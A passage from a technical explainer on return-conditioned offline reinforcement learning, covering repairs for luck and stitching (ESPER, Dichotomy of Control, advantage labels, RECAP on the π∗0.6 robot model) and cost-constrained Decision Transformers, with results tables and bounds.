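Researchers have since proposed many fixes for the stitching problem. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists intermediate waypoints, labels from Q-learning and adaptive history lengths, and says such methods have overcome it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that pure return-conditioned imitation may struggle when the stitched path never appeared in the data. Both can be right, since the warning is about pure imitation and the fixes add to it.

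### Averages in place of returns

ESPER, the repair that Paster and colleagues propose, changes the labels so that they contain no luck. It has three stages:

1. A network reads each recorded trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Training favours clusters that help a second network predict the actions, and penalises clusters that help a third network predict the next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
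3. The policy trains as usual, with these averages as its labels.

In the gambling task, a good clustering puts all uses of an action together, whether they won or lost. The labels are then −5, −2.5 and 1, and the model takes only the third action when asked for 1. The model delivers the requested return on average, but in any one episode a user who asks for −5 still gets 5 or −15.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it neglects the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. Half the data come from a strong player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on the opponent to neglect it. In 2048, a sliding puzzle, new tiles appear at random, and the player wins by building a tile of value 128. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is conservative Q-learning.

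| Task | Decision Transformer | Return conditioning, small network | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On the gambling task, Decision Transformer's score was within the noise of the predicted −0.17. In the game 2048, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5 percent of them brought ESPER closer to its targets but did not improve return conditioning. Users could set ESPER to win from 30 to 80 percent of games. Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to contain misleading luck, so ESPER's gains on them are probably larger than on most existing benchmarks. On the nine D4RL datasets, which have almost no randomness, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7.

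ESPER removes the cause of the gambling failure if its clusters do not depend on luck. When they did, performance fell, as the theorem predicts. The clustering relies on a good model of the environment and on training that is sensitive to its settings. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER does not account for random rewards and gives the same label to two very different behaviours if their average returns are equal.

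ESPER does not solve stitching. In a deterministic environment, the best clustering gives each trajectory its own cluster, so the labels are the original returns. The recordings from A therefore keep their label of 0.

### A learned code with no luck in it

Dichotomy of Control replaces the number with a learned code that summarises the next 20 steps of a recording. The code may contain information about the actions. It may not contain any about a reward or next state beyond what the history and the latest action already reveal. In the notation of information theory, if *r* is the next reward,

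**MI(r ; z | h) = 0 and MI(s′ ; z | h) = 0**

where MI is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The second equation is the condition from Paster and colleagues' theorem, and the first extends it to random rewards.

To act, the system samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and conditions on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates equal the average returns the model will achieve, provided that the data match the environment, the networks make no errors and both equations hold exactly. In practice, the equations may not hold exactly, because training only penalises violations of them.

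Dichotomy of Control was tested on the two-action problem in which lucky wins are as common as ordinary ones. With 1,000 samples, it came close to the best possible average, while return conditioning still chose the two actions about equally often. A second test used a grid of slippery ice, where the agent sometimes slides sideways. When 30 percent of the actions in the data were random, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as Decision Transformer. At 70 percent, it still performed reasonably well, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation.

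This approach deals with luck more completely than ESPER does, but users can no longer make a simple numerical request. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't solve stitching. A code describes the future of one recording, and no recording from A has a future that includes C.

### Labels from a value function

Labels from a learned value function can address both problems. The 2023 Q-Learning Decision Transformer replaces recorded returns with conservative estimates of value. On the gambling task, exact estimates would be −5, −2.5 and 1, as with ESPER. On the map, the move from A to B would get a label of 1, because B leads to C. The relabeled data would then cover a request for 1 at A, although the recordings contain no successful trip from A.

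A model that reads the history may still go wrong at B. Elastic Decision Transformer, also from 2023, varies the length of the history at run time. If it drops A from the history at B, it can follow the second set of recordings. The two repairs therefore remove different parts of the cause on this map.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that replaced labels may not match the targets at run time. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 or 6 with equal probability, and the next state is worth 2. The action's label is 6. The loop lowers the target from 6 to 0 after a reward of 6, and to 4 after a reward of 2, but in training the next state's label was 2 in both cases.

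Their own method keeps the recorded returns as labels and trains a critic, a network that estimates the average μ and the spread σ of the return after each action. While the policy learns to imitate, it also pays a penalty based on

**((R − μ) ÷ σ)²**

where *R* is the target and μ and σ belong to the action that the policy chose. The penalty pushes the policy towards actions whose average return is near the target. On the same two-action problem that Yang and colleagues used, this method also came close to the best possible average.

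But dividing by σ can undo the repair. In the gambling task, the first action has an average of −5 and a spread of 10, so a target of 5 gives a penalty of 1. The third action is closer to the target on average, but its spread is almost zero, so its penalty is very large and the critic would rank the gamble above it. This weakness doesn't appear in the two-action problem because both actions there have the same spread.

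All of these methods also depend on an accurate value function, and Wang and colleagues keep the imitation loss partly to limit the harm from actions whose value is overestimated. The main attraction of return conditioning was its simple supervised training, and adding a value function makes training less simple.

### Repeating the process with new data

Users who can run the model can also record its behaviour, relabel the recordings and train again. This helps with some requests on the gambling task. After one round, a model asked for a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time. Retraining on its recordings under that request reduces this to a fifth and raises the average return from −0.17 to 0.3. Further rounds bring the average return towards 1. Retraining doesn't help with a request for 5, because the model already takes the first action every time.

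*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses such repeated training in general and treats Decision Transformer as roughly a single round of it. The paper proves that repeated training converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. The behaviour is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic, which helps to explain the good results on simulated robots.

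Outside that case, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities can make the success rate jump. For unlimited rounds, the near-optimality results cover the basic method in two special cases, one of which is a task with a unique optimal policy. They also cover, without such restrictions, a variant that mixes some random actions into the policy after each round. Online Decision Transformer, which continues training on its own trials, is similar to that variant. The analysis assumes a finite number of states and ignores errors from limited data and imperfect networks, so it does not establish how close to deterministic a real robot's surroundings must be.

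### Opponents better than those in the data

An opponent is also a source of luck, and may play differently once the model is in use. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) extends Paster and colleagues' theorem to games. The guarantee holds if the new opponent plays as the recorded opponents did in the episodes that reached the requested return. When that return is high, those are often the episodes in which the opponent made mistakes.

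Labelling actions with their average return does not remove this problem. Tang and colleagues built a game in which one action guarantees a return of at least 1, while a good opponent can hold the other action's return to 0. Against the random opponent in the data, the riskier action had the higher average return, so methods like ESPER gave it the higher label. Their method, ARDT, instead labels each action with its worst-case return, assuming that the opponent gives the most damaging reply found in the data and that the player then makes the best recorded move.

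The methods were compared at Connect Four after training on a mixture of nearly random and nearly perfect games. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Share of opponent's moves that are optimal | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT performed best against the 70 percent opponent, but all three methods lost almost every game to a perfect opponent. The models moved first, and a perfect first player can always win Connect Four, so a better policy existed. When Tang and colleagues set the labels very close to the true worst case, ARDT played too cautiously against an opponent that often blundered.

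In ARDT's experiments, the only randomness comes from the players' choices. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) addresses games with both an opponent and chance, such as dice games, and relabels the recordings with more conservative value estimates.

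## Labelling actions as better or worse than usual

A recorded return reflects both the quality of the actions and the luck that followed them. Advantage labels reduce the role of luck by comparing averages. The advantage of action *a* in situation *s* is

**A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)**

Here Q is the average return after that action, and V is the average return from the same situation over all the actions the behaviour policy takes there. In both cases, the behaviour policy makes every later choice.

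In the gambling task from the previous section, the three actions average −5, −2.5 and 1, and the policy that recorded the data averages −2.17, so the actions' advantages are −2.83, −0.33 and 3.17. Suppose we label each recorded action "better than usual" if its advantage is positive and "worse than usual" if not. The first action is labelled "worse than usual" even when it happens to win 5. Only the third action is ever labelled "better than usual", so a model asked for "better than usual" takes it every time.

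The user also no longer has to guess what return to ask for. A return of 7 may be easy to reach from one starting point and impossible from another, but in most situations some actions are better than average. However, the user can ask only for good or bad behaviour, not a particular return.

### The need for a good value estimate

Recordings contain only individual returns, so developers have to estimate the averages. One shortcut is to estimate only V and subtract it from each recording's return. In the gambling task, the labels then again depend heavily on luck. A win of 5 is 7.17 above average, so the first action gets the better label whenever it wins. The second action gets it half the time and the third every time. A model trained on these labels takes the third action half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Its average return is about −1.4, which is better than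 the random policy's but far below 1.

Errors in V also distort the labels. If the estimate for some situation is too low, ordinary actions there look better than usual, and the model learns to imitate them. The labels are also distorted if the network has memorised how each recording ended, because its estimate of the average outcome then includes that recording's luck.

A good value estimate can also help with stitching. On the earlier map of A, B and C, suppose half the visits to B ended at C, for a reward of 1, while every recording from A earned 0. The value of B is then 0.5 and the value of A is 0, so moving from A to B gets the better label. At B, going on to C gets the better label and turning back gets the worse one. A model asked for "better than usual" can therefore travel from A to C, although no recording did. This works only if the developers measure the advantage over a short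 stretch, not by the final return, and if neither the value estimate nor the policy at B depends on how the robot got there.

### From a label to a better policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that favouring actions with high advantages cannot lower the expected return. They call their method CFGRL. Write *b*(a | s) for the behaviour policy, since β will stand for a weight from here on. The new policy is

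**π(a | s) ∝ b(a | s) × f(A(s, a))**

where *f* is any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the behaviour policy, the average advantage in every situation is zero by definition. The new policy moves probability towards actions with higher advantages, so its average advantage is zero or more. A standard result in reinforcement learning then implies that its return is at least as high as the behaviour policy's.

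Raising *f* to a power β keeps it non-negative and non-decreasing, so the policy b × f^β is also an improvement. A larger β favours good actions more strongly but takes the policy further from the recorded behaviour.

Now let *f* be the probability that an action gets the label *I*, "better than usual". By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to b(a | s, I) ÷ b(a | s), which is how much more common the action is among the recordings with the label. Substituting this for *f* gives

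**π(a | s) ∝ b(a | s) × [b(a | s, I) ÷ b(a | s)]^β**

The formula needs only predictions with the label and predictions without it. One network can supply both if training sometimes omits the label, which CFGRL does in 10 percent of examples. Setting β to 0 gives the behaviour policy, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary conditioning on the label. Values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect. This technique, which made STEVE-1 follow its goals, is called classifier-free guidance because it needs no separate network, or classifier, to predict the label.

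A robot's joint movements are continuous, so a program cannot list every action and compute its probability. Many robot models instead start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form an action, a process called diffusion or flow matching. At each step, the network computes a direction of adjustment, which corresponds to the direction in which the logarithm of the action's probability rises fastest. Logarithms turn the product above into a sum, so the combined direction is

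**∇ log b(a | s) + β × [∇ log b(a | s, I) − ∇ log b(a | s)]**

The program computes the direction with and without the label, then adds β times the difference to the direction without it. The user can change β without retraining the model. The proof assumes true advantages and exact sampling from the product formula, but a real system has neither.

### Two actions, with β at 1 and 2

In the cup robot example, grasping the handle leads to delivery 90 percent of the time and grasping the rim 50 percent, and the average delivery rate from the counter is 58 percent. If a delivery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the advantages are 0.32 for the handle and −0.08 for the rim. If the labels are exact, only handle grasps are labelled better than usual, so a model conditioned on that label grasps the handle every time. Conditioned on "delivery", it did so only 31 percent of the time.

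Real labels contain errors. Suppose that 90 percent of handle grasps and 30 percent of rim grasps get the better label.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, before dividing by the total | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 |
| Rim, before dividing by the total | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 |
| Chance of a handle grasp | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| Chance of delivery | 58% | 67% | 78% |

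Doubling the weight β has the same effect here as conditioning on the label, recording the new behaviour, labelling it at the same rates and conditioning again. As β grows further, the model grasps the handle almost every time. But if bad value estimates had given the better label to more rim grasps than handle grasps, a larger β would have pushed the model towards the rim.

Frans and colleagues used the simplest possible label, which marks an action as positive if its estimated advantage is zero or more. In theory, β then makes no difference, because *f* is always 0 or 1 and raising it to the power β changes nothing. In practice, they found that changing β could still improve performance, possibly because a network learns the label imperfectly. The actions it predicts when given the positive label would then still include some poor ones, which guidance can suppress.

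### Guidance in simulated tasks

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with other ways of turning a value estimate into a policy, using the same estimate for every method. CFGRL had the best or joint best average on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. On one robot-arm task, it succeeded 50 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the next best method. It did clearly worse than the best method on some of the others, scoring 19 against 38 on one maze. Results also varied a good deal between training runs.

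The alternatives have a comparable setting that controls how far the policy may move from the recordings, but changing it requires retraining. CFGRL needs one training run, followed by a search over β. That search still requires trials of the task, as choosing a target return does.

Guidance can strengthen other conditions too. A second set of experiments used a goal as the condition and no value function. Raising β from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three, though many of the changes were small. In the largest maze for a simulated point, the success rate rose from 4 to 30 percent. The cup example shows why this can work. With "delivery" as the condition, a β of 3 would raise the share of handle grasps from 31 to 59 percent.

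### RECAP and the robot model π∗0.6

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used advantage labels to train real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trained with a method called RECAP. The company's post announcing the model, *π∗0.6* (17 November 2025), compares the training to a person learning to build boxes through instruction, coaching and then practice.

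The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots, with advantage labels already in place. It then trains on demonstrations of one target task, all labelled positive. After that, RECAP repeats a cycle:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
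2. The developers train a value function on all the data for the task so far.
3. A program uses the value function to label each recorded action.
4. The developers train the policy on all the data, including the failures, with the labels as an extra input.

**The value function.** Each step gives a reward of −1, success adds no further penalty, and failure adds a large one. The value of a situation in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function is a network that predicts this number from the camera images and the instruction. It outputs probabilities for 201 ranges of values and is trained to match what happened in each recording. Amin and colleagues accept that Q-learning could in principle give better estimates, but they found this approach simple and very reliable. They also train the network on some images and text from the web to stop it memorising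 the recordings.

During practice on a task, the program calculates an action's advantage over the next 50 steps, or one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later predicts 900. The robot has come 100 steps closer to the end in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If it had dropped the shirt and the second prediction were 1,020, the advantage would be −70. Luck within that second still affects the label, but later luck affects it only through the average that the value function predicts. In the initial training, the program instead uses the result of the whole episode, which is the shortcut that failed in the gambling task. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisier, but report that it works well with large amounts of varied data.

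An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which differs between tasks. In the initial training, about 30 percent of the demonstration data are positive. In later rounds, usually about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts are. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the model was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10 percent were positive, so being better than average was not enough for an action to count as positive.

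The training input contains the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before the actions. Training leaves these words out 30 percent of the time so that guidance is possible. At run time, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". The value function is not used at run time, so it adds no computation while the robot acts.

Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the expert's actions are good. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) concede that people don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt an attempt. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found, and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve finer points such as speed.

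Repeating the cycle matters because an advantage compares an action with past behaviour. Once the robot improves, an action that used to be better than usual may be ordinary. Each round starts from the initially trained model, not the previous round's model, because this prevented the policy from drifting. A round takes about 200 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, though individual rounds ranged from 20 to 520 hours.

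### What the robots achieved

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the version trained only on demonstrations of the task. The final model more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and a varied laundry task. Its success rate exceeded 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

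For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds with no human corrections raised throughput by 50 percent. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but doubled after the second.

These gains come from new data, human corrections and labels together. To isolate the method's effect, Amin and colleagues used the same data from the T-shirt task to train with two alternative methods. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher advantages, so it learns little from poor attempts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reward-maximising algorithm that makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

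AWR and PPO both fell far short of RECAP's throughput and had trouble improving on the demonstration-trained model. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO was stable only when each update could change the policy very little, and then it did not perform well. The comparison covers only one task, and PPO did not get the steady supply of fresh attempts it normally relies on. Both alternatives started from π0.6, the earlier model without advantage labels, so RECAP's lead may partly reflect its different initial training.

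The conference version adds a test of whether training on the robot's autonomous attempts helps. A model trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than one also trained on those attempts. The balance between the two sources varied by task, and using both generally worked best.

Another experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the demonstration-trained model often failed. After two rounds of 600 trajectories each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own attempts alone, but the 2025 paper's appendix also lists 658 correction episodes for the test. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific mistake with fairly little data, but it is unclear whether it can do so without human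 help.

### Why RECAP uses a threshold instead of a large β

Raising either the threshold or β makes the policy favour the best actions more strongly. In the cup example, 42 percent of all grasps had the positive label. Suppose a stricter threshold leaves the label on 60 percent of handle grasps and 5 percent of rim grasps, a total of 16 percent of all grasps. Plain conditioning, with β at 1, then gives the handle a probability of 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 percent, compared with 69 percent under the old labels with β at 2.

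Amin and colleagues prefer the threshold for two reasons. First, a high β can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make the robot too aggressive. For example, if two good movements differ from the average by a few centimetres, guidance may produce one that differs by twice as much, even though nobody recorded such a movement. With a threshold, the model still imitates movements from the data. Second, π∗0.6 also outputs some of its predictions as text-like tokens, one after another, and their form of guidance affects only the continuous movements.

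Amin and colleagues set β to 1 by default and to about 1.5 to 2.5 where higher values helped. Changing the threshold requires new training, and a very strict threshold leaves few positive examples. They chose their thresholds because they worked, and in the conference version they call for more systematic tests of this choice and of the rule for labelling corrections.

### Results from other teams

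*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP with its own method, FERT, which uses neither a value function nor advantage labels. FERT takes the last few seconds before a failure, searches successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more often on what the robot did in those moments. Both methods started from the same policy on each of five real tasks, and each final policy was tested in 120 trials per task on robots that had not collected training data.

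| | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over five tasks | 81.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Success rate in packing a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

RECAP's drop on the phone task is five trials out of 120, which could easily be chance, but FERT's lead there is too large to be chance. The reasons for that lead are harder to establish. The FERT paper used its own version of RECAP on π0, an older robot model, and ran it for a single round on a fixed dataset, while FERT kept collecting new attempts with updated policies. In Amin and colleagues' box task, RECAP's throughput improved only after a second round. The comparison also measures success but not speed, where π∗0.6 made some of its largest gains. It does show that one round of RECAP on a different model may bring little benefit.

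*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a related label, a number from 0 to 1. Successful attempts and recoveries from mistakes get 1, and the actions that led to a mistake before a recovery get 0. In attempts that failed outright, the label starts from an estimate of the progress made and shrinks quickly, to an eighth of that estimate at the halfway point. The early part of a failed attempt can therefore serve as an example of a fairly good approach. At run time, the robot always receives a label of 1.

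Unlike an advantage, this label doesn't compare an action with the average from the same situation, so a slow success and a fast one both get 1. On tasks with deliberately introduced errors, the method raised average success from 20 to 75 percent. Part of the gain may come from an earlier training stage that separates each recovery from the rest of its recording, so that the robot doesn't learn the mistake as the first step of the correction. Liufu and colleagues did not test their method against RECAP or claim that it performs better.

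### Separate labels for speed, quality and mistakes

For π0.7, the company's later model from April 2026, Ai and colleagues replaced the advantage label with three simpler ones. None of them needs a value function, because a program computes one by counting steps and people assign the other two.

| Field in the prompt | What it records in training | Setting at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, to the nearest 500 steps | 15th percentile for the task |
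| Quality | A rating of the whole episode from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this stretch, such as a missed grasp | False |

The labels are ordinary text in the prompt, next to the task and the current step. A prompt for peeling vegetables might include "Speed: 8000", "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false". The speed field gives the episode's length in timesteps, so a higher number means a slower robot. At 50 timesteps per second, 8,000 take 160 seconds. Setting the field to the 15th percentile of recorded episode lengths requests a fast episode within the range the recordings cover.

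These labels describe what happened without comparing it with the average outcome from the same situation. A laundry episode may be short because the shirt came out of the basket almost flat. The speed field therefore partly reflects luck, as a target return does, and in a task with a reward of -1 per step the two contain nearly the same information. The mistake field is closer to an advantage label because it applies to a short stretch of behaviour.

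Training omits all three fields in 15 percent of examples and also drops each one separately 5 percent of the time, so that the model also learns to make the unlabelled predictions used in guidance. Ai and colleagues applied guidance to these fields on dexterous tasks, with β set to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. Their formula, as written, starts from the labelled prediction instead of the unlabelled one, so these values correspond to 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2 on RECAP's scale.

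Labels that told good behaviour from bad let Ai and colleagues train π0.7 on failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and the runs of earlier models. These runs included π∗0.6's practice, so π0.7 could copy what the specialised models had learned. A single π0.7 model performed about as well as the separate RECAP models for espresso, laundry and boxes, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and box building.

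The labels only partly explain this. π0.7 did worse without them, but it also did worse on every task when trained with the labels but without the robots' autonomous runs. The labels were useful partly because the data contained strong performances to label.

Ai and colleagues tested the value of labels more directly on the T-shirt and shorts task. They ranked human demonstrations by speed and fold quality and built four datasets from the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent. On each dataset they trained two models from scratch, one with the labels and one without. Average data quality fell as the datasets grew, but the labelled models kept improving, while the unlabelled ones could get worse.

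The identity from the first section would suggest this result. A model trained without labels copies the whole mixture of demonstrations, so adding poor ones makes poor folding more likely. A model trained with labels can associate poor folding with low ratings and still learn from those demonstrations how cloth moves and which situations can arise. Ai and colleagues did not test whether adding the same number of good demonstrations would have helped more. They also always requested quality 5, so their results show that the labels improve performance, but not whether requesting quality 3 would produce folding of that standard.

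## Conditioning on costs and constraints

A reward is an awkward way to state a limit. Suppose engineers deduct 2 from the cup robot's reward for each collision. A robot that saves three steps by bumping into a chair still comes out 1 ahead. A constrained decision problem avoids this trade by giving each step a separate cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to

**maximise the average return, while keeping the average total cost ≤ κ**

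where κ is the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a single reward function can hardly capture both progress and traffic law.

Many methods train the policy for a specific limit κ by raising a penalty on cost until the policy's estimated cost meets κ, so every new limit requires another round of training. These methods are also sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. A value estimate that is 10 percent too low for every action still ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is 10 percent too low lets the policy exceed the limit.

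A conditioned model takes the limit as an input, so a user can change the limit for each run, but the model can still exceed it. Developers can also enforce a limit outside the model. A filter checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones, and a planner discards candidate plans that break the limit. Both methods work whatever the model outputs, but each needs its own way to predict which actions are unsafe.

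### Two running targets

Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), by Liu and colleagues, adds a cost-to-go to Decision Transformer's sequence. The cost-to-go is the sum of the costs from a given step to the end of the episode. At run time, the user sets a target return and a target cost, and after each step the loop subtracts the reward from the target return and the cost from the target cost. If the target return is 80 and the target cost is 10, a step with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 leaves targets of 77 and 9.

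Adding the second target does not by itself keep the model within the limit, for two reasons. First, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training teaches the model to match both targets. A user who sets a limit of 10 would be happy with a cost of 3, but the model has learned to imitate runs with a cost of 10. Second, the two targets can conflict.

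### A request that no recording meets

Suppose the data contain 100 runs from the same starting point.

| Number of runs | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 5 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 |

A user asks for a return of 100 at a cost of 5. Half the runs reached that return and a fifth had that cost, but none did both. With zero coverage, the network has to generalise, and it can miss in several ways:

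- It copies the fast runs, which gives a return of 100 at four times the permitted cost.
- It copies the runs that cost 5, which keeps the limit but falls 30 short on return.
- It does each half the time, which averages 85 at a cost of 12.5 and misses both targets.
- It blends them. If the fast runs pass a table on the left and the others pass it on the right, the average steering command leads into the table.

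The error can grow during the episode. After a sixth collision, the cost-to-go is −1, which appears in no recording because costs are never negative.

Most users would prefer the result that keeps the limit, and Liu and colleagues add examples of it to the training data. Their program picks a random cost limit, then a return higher than any recording achieved at that cost. It copies the recording with the highest return within the limit and raises the copy's labels to match the impossible request, which makes them deliberately false, unlike ordinary hindsight labels. In the example, it would copy a run that earned 70 at a cost of 5 and add 30 to every return-to-go. The model then learns to respond to "100 at cost 5" with the highest-return behaviour in the data that stays within the limit.

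CDT also outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Liu and colleagues tested it on five simulated driving, flying and running tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table gives averages, with cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
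| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe recordings only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

CDT stayed within the cost limit with little loss of return. When Liu and colleagues raised the target return and held the cost target fixed, the version without relabelled copies eventually exceeded the limit, while the full version's return and cost levelled off. The achieved cost also followed the cost target closely.

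The relabelling looks for the recording with the best return at a low cost, so it favours reckless runs that happened to hit nothing. Liu and colleagues simulated such luck on a drone task by giving 2 percent of the high-cost recordings false low costs. CDT's cost rose from 0.58 of the limit to 0.86 with one safeguard against outliers, and to 1.32 with another.

### The theorem on joint targets

Bai and colleagues extend the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which covered return alone, to requests for a return and a cost together. *H* is again the number of steps and ε the measure of randomness, which now covers costs too. The coverage term α_F is the probability that the behaviour policy achieves the requested return and the requested cost in the same episode, from the starting state where that is least likely. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that fits them exactly, and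 targets that fall by each reward and cost received. For some constant *K*, and averaging over starting states,

**requested return − achieved return ≤ K ε (1/α_F + 2) H²**

**requested cost − achieved cost ≤ K ε (1/α_F + 2) H²**

As printed, the second line bounds how far the cost can fall below the requested value, but users worry about the cost exceeding it. The proof also works for the absolute difference, so a similar bound should hold for costs above the requested value.

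Joint coverage can be much lower than coverage of either target. If one recording in ten reaches the requested return, one in ten has the requested cost, and the two are independent, then one in a hundred does both. For 10 steps, with ε at 0.0001 and *K* at 1, the limit on the shortfall rises from 0.12 for one target to about 1 for both. Return and cost usually conflict, which makes joint successes even rarer. In the example of 100 runs, α_F is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

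Bai and colleagues respond with a method called RCDT, which changes CDT's training in three ways:

- **Weights.** Each trajectory τ, with return R(τ) and cost C(τ), counts in proportion to exp(αR(τ)) × sigmoid(γ(c − C(τ))). The sigmoid is a smooth switch from 1 to 0 as the cost passes a reference level *c*, and α and γ set how strongly return and cost matter. With *c* at 10, γ at 0.5 and α at 0.01, a run with return 70 and cost 5 would count about 100 times as much as one with return 100 and cost 20.
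- **Value estimates.** A Q-function rewards the model for choosing actions with high expected returns, so that it does not become too cautious.
- **A cost penalty.** A second network estimates the cost that follows each action. The penalty grows while the policy's estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks while it is below.

The weights give good trajectories more influence, but they cannot add outcomes that are missing from the data. The value and cost estimates can guide the model beyond the recorded trajectories only if they are accurate.

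### Violations and returns on 34 tasks

Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on DSRL, a public collection of recordings for safe control. Its 34 tasks cover navigation, running and circling robots, and simulated driving. Each task has three cost limits, such as 10, 20 and 40 for driving. CDT and RCDT were trained once per task and conditioned on each limit. TraC, which learns to imitate desirable trajectories and avoid undesirable ones, needed a separate model for each limit. Returns are scaled from 0 for the worst recording to 1 for the best.

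| Method | Tasks over the limit | Return, SafetyGym | Return, BulletSafetyGym | Return, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | 5 of 34 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| CDT | 11 of 34 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| TraC | 4 of 34 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Imitation of safe recordings | 6 of 34 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

RCDT clearly improves on CDT, especially at driving, where it achieves a higher return at a lower cost. It also achieves higher returns than TraC and is more flexible, but it broke the cost limit on one more task. RCDT's worst result was on a car-circling task, where its cost averaged 2.46 times the limit.

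These scores are averages over all three limits and five training runs, so they can hide violations of the strictest limit. For example, a model with costs of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 times the three limits averages 0.93 and counts as safe.

When Bai and colleagues discarded the 40 percent of half-cheetah trajectories with the highest returns, CDT's cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75. The theorem would suggest such an increase, but the same change made no difference to safety on the walker. Their test of RCDT's separate parts used three tasks on which plain CDT was already well within the limit, so it gives little evidence about which part prevents violations.

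### Several limits at once

With several limits, a recording has to match every cost as well as the return, so the data covers even fewer of the possible combinations. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots with two or three limits. One limit was on leaving a safe area or colliding, another was on moving too fast, and the harder tasks added a third on moving too slowly.

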